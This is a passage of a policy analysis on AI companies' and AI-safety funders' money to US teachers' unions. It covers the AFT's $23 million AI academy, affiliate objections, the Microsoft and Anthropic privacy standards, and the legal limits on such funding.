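Dilution would also be hard to spot. A court cannot easily decide whether a "broad scientific consensus" exists, so legislators would have to say who measures it. They would also have to define which abilities count as superintelligence, in a way that covers the systems the campaigners fear without banning software that schools already use. The campaigners would have to do that technical work themselves.

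The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, are on the left, but Bannon and Beck have also endorsed a prohibition, so partisan identification is a smaller problem than the sponsorship suggests. Campaigners would lose the advantage of support from both sides if the AFT became the bill's most visible supporter. They might do better to ask the union to meet quietly with Democrats while conservative signatories approach Republicans. They could also ask a friendly local to propose the declaration's sentence on superintelligence as a resolution at the AFT's 2028 convention, where delegates could debate it for the first time.

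## Taking money from AI companies or safety funders

A campaign that wants more than a signature from a teachers' union may offer to pay for work such as a policy adviser or a course for members. AI companies already fund work like this at the AFT, and the argument their money has caused inside the union is a good guide to how members might react to money from other funders.

### The National Academy for AI Instruction

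On 8 July 2025 the AFT and its New York City local, the UFT, launched the National Academy for AI Instruction to train teachers in using AI. Three companies promised it $23 million over five years. Microsoft is giving $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million and Anthropic $500,000, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026). The site is hostile to the union, but its figures add up to the total the AFT announced. OpenAI also promised technical help, priority access to its technology and credits for building classroom tools.

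The academy wants to train 400,000 educators, who teach more than 7.2 million pupils, according to Education International's *United States* (2025). The funding works out at $57.50 per educator, or about $3 per pupil, which is a low price for introducing a company's products to a tenth of the country's teachers. Teachers at the academy will also give developers feedback on their tools.

The $4.6 million a year is less than 2 per cent of the AFT's spending, so the union could manage without it. The academy probably could not continue in its present form.

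The AFT's executive council endorsed the academy on 22 July 2025. In AFT's *On the Formation of a National Academy for AI Instruction*, the council promised that the union would remain the "lead educational voice" and that educators would have "robust representation" on decision-making bodies. It did not specify how many seats educators would have or who would approve the curriculum. The endorsement came two weeks after the launch and six weeks after the two unions' presidents signed an agreement with OpenAI. Council members may have discussed the plan earlier, but their minutes are not public, as a critical blog post, *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25*, points out.

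In May 2026 Randi Weingarten said the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum, Sparks reported. Weingarten is well placed to know, but she also negotiated the deal. An outsider could test her claim by counting how often the courses use the funders' products rather than competitors', and checking whether they teach when not to use AI. Even a course the companies had not influenced could bring them customers if teachers practised on their software.

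The AFT argues that AI is already in schools and that teachers should help decide how schools use it. In the AFT's launch-day email, Weingarten also wrote that "no one is going to help us but us," and that the Trump administration was hostile to public education and had tried to impose a ten-year block on AI regulation.

She had given another reason at a labour conference in January 2024, in remarks the blog post quotes. She said technology companies had tried to replace teachers, failed, and discovered that they needed educators' co-operation to make money. She also warned that if people did not learn to master generative AI, "human beings will not run the world, but machines will." Her warning resembles the campaigners' fear of losing control, but she offered it as a reason to work with the companies.

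### The affiliates' objection

On 17 September 2025 the representative bodies of the Los Angeles and San Francisco teachers' unions voted to oppose the AFT's acceptance of the $23 million. The CFT's state council followed on 4 October. In its resolution, CFT (2025), the council asked the AFT to disclose its legal and financial arrangements with technology companies, and barred CFT officers and staff from accepting pay from such companies or taking part in events those companies sponsor. Officers and staff need the approval of the CFT's executive council to help with any AFT programme the companies subsidise.

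The CFT argues that the AFT's funding from AI companies has created "a massive conflict of interest." The companies want teachers to use more AI, and OpenAI described its donation as a way to equip 400,000 teachers to use the technology. The CFT says the conflict undermines some members' efforts to keep untested AI tools out of their classrooms and to stop employers from replacing librarians and teachers' aides with software.

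A conflict of interest can exist without misconduct. An honest judge who owns shares in a company still should not hear its case, because she has a reason to favour one side. The AFT has a conflict in this sense, although calling it "massive" is debatable because the money is a small part of its budget.

Whether the money has undermined members is a separate question, which depends on what the AFT did. Good evidence would be a case where the union softened a demand after a funder objected, refused to help a local resist a funder's product, or recommended that product over a better one. The resolution gives no such case. It suggests that technology companies "may have" paid for AFT grants to locals, but even according to the blog post it cites, the evidence does not prove that Microsoft is using the union to market its products.

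The St Paul contract is some evidence against the CFT's conclusion. The AFT had been working with Microsoft since December 2023 and still helped the St Paul local bargain for limits on AI.

### What the AFT did while taking the money

The AFT's later demands are evidence of independence only if they could cost its funders something. Its proposed ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools would cost Anthropic very little directly, because Anthropic requires Claude's users to be at least 18. OpenAI's terms already exclude children under 13. Microsoft has more to lose because it sells software to schools for every age group.

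The AFT's opposition to pre-emption put it at odds with OpenAI, which had asked the federal government in 2025 to shield developers from state AI laws. But the union agreed with another funder, Anthropic, whose chief executive had opposed the ten-year moratorium that year. A technology tax could cost all three companies money. The AFT's most direct challenge to them was signing the Pro-Human AI Declaration, since OpenAI is openly trying to build superintelligence. The declaration is non-binding, but the union would probably not have signed it if the funding had bought its silence.

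The union's conduct was less reassuring when Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers in the summer of 2026. The announcement quoted Weingarten on their joint work on a "Gold Standard" for privacy and safety. She did not endorse the product, but Anthropic had not yet signed the standard. The National Education Policy Center published a sarcastic attack on her for appearing in the announcement while Anthropic was encouraging teachers to upload class lists and attendance records. In August, Anthropic clarified that uploading pupils' work without the district's approval could break federal privacy law (Sparks, 2026, *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*). The union would have been better protected if Weingarten had waited for Anthropic to sign the standard before appearing in its announcement.

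The NEA has taken much less money for AI work than the AFT. *An Uncomfortable Union* (2026), by Emily Cherkin and Denise Champney, who oppose the partnerships, reports a $325,000 Microsoft grant to the NEA. It also reports that both unions signed a January 2026 letter to senators defending "carefully curated" technology in schools. The size of the grants cannot explain a position that both unions took. The NEA's national policy on classroom AI is also no stricter than the AFT's.

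The record therefore contains little sign that the companies bought the AFT's position, but it cannot show what the union would have done without their money. The union might have called for limits on classroom AI a year earlier. The money may also have kept rules on frontier AI out of the AFT's July 2026 resolution, though the CFT, which opposes taking the companies' money, has not demanded such rules either.

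### The agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic

In July 2025 Weingarten said that teachers could not protect pupils' data alone and that the union needed "digital agreements with the companies", as quoted in *AFT’s Randi Weingarten on Kids’ Screen Time, AI, and Engaging Conservatives* (Sparks, 2025). In May 2026 she complained that the companies were slow to accept the academy's standards because doing so would require them to change their products. Microsoft signed on 7 September 2026.

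The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) is a contract between the academy and Microsoft, which funds it. Microsoft may not train AI models on data from pupils or teachers, except to improve safety features such as the detection of self-harm or grooming. The company also may not offer pupils chatbots designed to create emotional attachment. AI features that act for a pupil outside Microsoft's systems must be off by default, and Microsoft must report a data breach to the affected district within 72 hours.

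These terms protect a district only if it asks Microsoft to add them to its contract, which it can do without renegotiating the rest, according to K-12 Dive. The terms have been available since 1 November. Once they are added, the district can seek damages for a breach, or cancel the contract if Microsoft fails to fix a serious one.

The AFT's press release overstates the protections. It claims that students "can never be tracked", but the contract allows behavioural tracking if the district approves it in writing. Microsoft may also use data on how people use its products to improve those products, once it has removed identifying details. Sparks notes that AI can often identify the people in such data by combining small clues.

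The definition of a covered product is a bigger weakness. It includes AI services "primarily designed and marketed" for education and excludes general-purpose office, search and cloud software, even when schools use it. A reading tool made for pupils is covered, but an AI summary of a teacher's email about a pupil probably is not. The World Socialist Web Site concludes that Microsoft 365, Copilot and Teams are all outside the agreement. That may be too sweeping, since a version of Copilot made for schools could qualify. A district should still get Microsoft to list the covered products in writing.

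The same site argues that the bans on using AI to grade, discipline or monitor pupils restrict teachers and "impose nothing on Microsoft". That is true of the list of banned uses, which the academy only promises to teach. But another clause requires Microsoft's tools to allow human review of decisions.

Enforcement is also uncertain. The academy can withdraw its seal of approval, but not solely over an unfinished repair that Microsoft is working on diligently, and the contract sets no general deadline for repairs. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Mother Jones that the remedies for failing to comply vary between districts' contracts (*A teachers union and Microsoft just made an AI safety deal*, 2026). Microsoft has not yet obtained the required certification for managing AI systems and is aiming for the end of 2027. The agreement lasts two years, and the company can leave with 60 days'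 notice, although the ban on using the data for training is permanent.

Critics on the right are suspicious in much the same way as those on the left. Townhall's *The Phony Altruism of Big Tech* (2026) argues that Microsoft wants to be the "safe" choice so that schools will depend on its products, and that a tool can protect pupils' data while harming their learning. The contract calls the standard "a seal of excellence", which gives some support to this view. But a company can accept a useful rule for selfish reasons, and districts did not previously have these terms ready to use. The child-advocacy group Fairplay applauded the unions' efforts, according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI*.

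Anthropic accepted similar terms in November. Its agreement covers only Claude for Teachers, which has no tools for students, and may not cover other companies' products built on Claude, according to Education Week's *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude* (2026). OpenAI, which had promised the academy 20 times as much as Anthropic, was still negotiating, so the size of a company's donation is a poor guide to its willingness to accept the union's rules.

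Microsoft's contract does not require safety tests for catastrophic risks. Campaigners could ask the AFT to seek such a clause when the agreement comes up for renewal in 2028. But the union needs Microsoft's signature to keep the standard in force, so it has a reason to avoid antagonising the company even if the donations stop.

### Money from AI-risk funders

AI-risk funders do not sell software to schools, so they have no commercial reason to influence a teachers' union, but they do want its political support. A company may be satisfied if a union's training course brings it customers, whereas a safety funder may care most about the union's position on a bill. Members therefore have even more reason to ask whether a safety funder expects the union to take a particular position in return for a grant.

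Professional bodies have taken money from both kinds of funder. In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a membership body for scientists, used money from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google to place AI advisers in Senate offices. The Horizon Institute, a non-profit, was also placing fellows in Congress, with money from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk. Critics objected to both programmes because the people advising on AI rules were funded by groups with an interest in those rules. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute gave the Federation of American Scientists $1.5 million to study how AI affects global risks.

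Suppose a safety funder offers a teachers' union $150,000 a year for two years to employ an adviser on frontier AI. If the union announces the grant before its delegates debate the subject, they can allow for the funder's interest when they hear the adviser speak. If a newspaper reveals the grant after the debate, opponents can claim that the funder bought the vote, which would damage the union and the campaign.

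The union should choose the adviser and be free to publish her advice even if she opposes the bill the funder favours. It should also be allowed to keep the money if delegates reject the funder's position. A large union would not depend on $150,000, but the adviser's job would, so she might feel pressure to agree with the funder. The union could reduce that pressure by promising to employ her for the full two years whatever happens to the grant.

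The Gates Foundation gave the AFT more than $7.3 million between 2009 and 2014, according to the blog post, while Cherkin and Champney put the total at almost $11 million. Weingarten ended the arrangement because members distrusted the foundation's plans for education. A union that may want to stop taking a safety funder's money should decide in advance who will continue the work, or accept that it will stop.

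Members should also ask how the funder got its money. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its funds from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. A union that has refused Anthropic's money on principle would want to know about this connection, although it does not mean that the grants serve the company.

### What American law allows

The Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 generally makes it a crime for an employer to pay a union that represents its employees, seeks to represent them or would admit them as members. Exceptions include purchases at the market price. Congress wanted to stop employers from bribing the people who bargain with them. The AFT does not bargain with Microsoft, so the academy's funding is not the kind of payment Congress was most concerned about. But "would admit" is broad, so a union that accepts members from many occupations should consult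 a lawyer before taking a company's money. The act does not cover payments by public school districts, which are a matter for state law.

Different rules apply to charities that fund work on AI risk. They may not support or oppose a candidate for office, and may do only limited lobbying. Many choose a formula that caps their lobbying spending at 20 per cent of the first $500,000 of their charitable spending, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest, with an overall maximum of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year could spend up to $250,000 on lobbying, but only a quarter of that could go towards urging the public to contact legislators.

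If a charity pays a union to lobby for a bill on outside audits, the payment counts towards its lobbying limit. Asking union delegates to pass a resolution generally doesn't count, because delegates are not legislators. Private foundations face stricter rules. A heavy tax effectively prevents them from funding lobbying, and if they give to a union, they must check that it spends the money on charitable purposes.

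Unions can lobby with members' dues without a comparable limit. The funder could simply pay for research or training, and the union could pay for any lobbying. Spending its own money would also give members some evidence that the union itself wants the law.

### Checks for members and outsiders

Much of the money leaves a public record, although no single document covers all of it.

| Question | Where to look | What may be missing |
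|---|---|---|
| What did the union receive? | Its yearly LM-2 report to the Labor Department, which itemises receipts of $5,000 or more | Money paid directly to a separate academy |
| Did a company pay the union or its officers? | The company's LM-10 report and the officers' LM-30 reports | Payments that the law exempts |
| What did a charity or foundation give? | Its tax return, Form 990 or 990-PF | Recent grants, because returns appear months later |
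| Who controls the work? | The grant agreement and the list of board members | Informal pressure |
| What happens when the grant ends? | The programme's budget and staff contracts | Promises that nobody wrote down |

Readers can check whether an AI-risk funder has paid a particular union by comparing the union's report with the funder's tax return. If the academy is a charity, its tax return would show its total donations, but the public copy would not have to name the donors, so the grant agreement is the most useful document to request. According to the blog post, in August 2025 the AFT had not published its contracts with technology companies or a full account of the money.

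The Microsoft agreement contains a good model for such contracts. Microsoft must pay for a study of how well AI products used in schools serve different groups of pupils, but the academy or a university will choose the researchers. Microsoft may not "influence, limit, delay, edit, suppress, or prevent" their work. AFT members could ask for the same terms in the academy's own funding agreements, and a safety funder could offer them without being asked.
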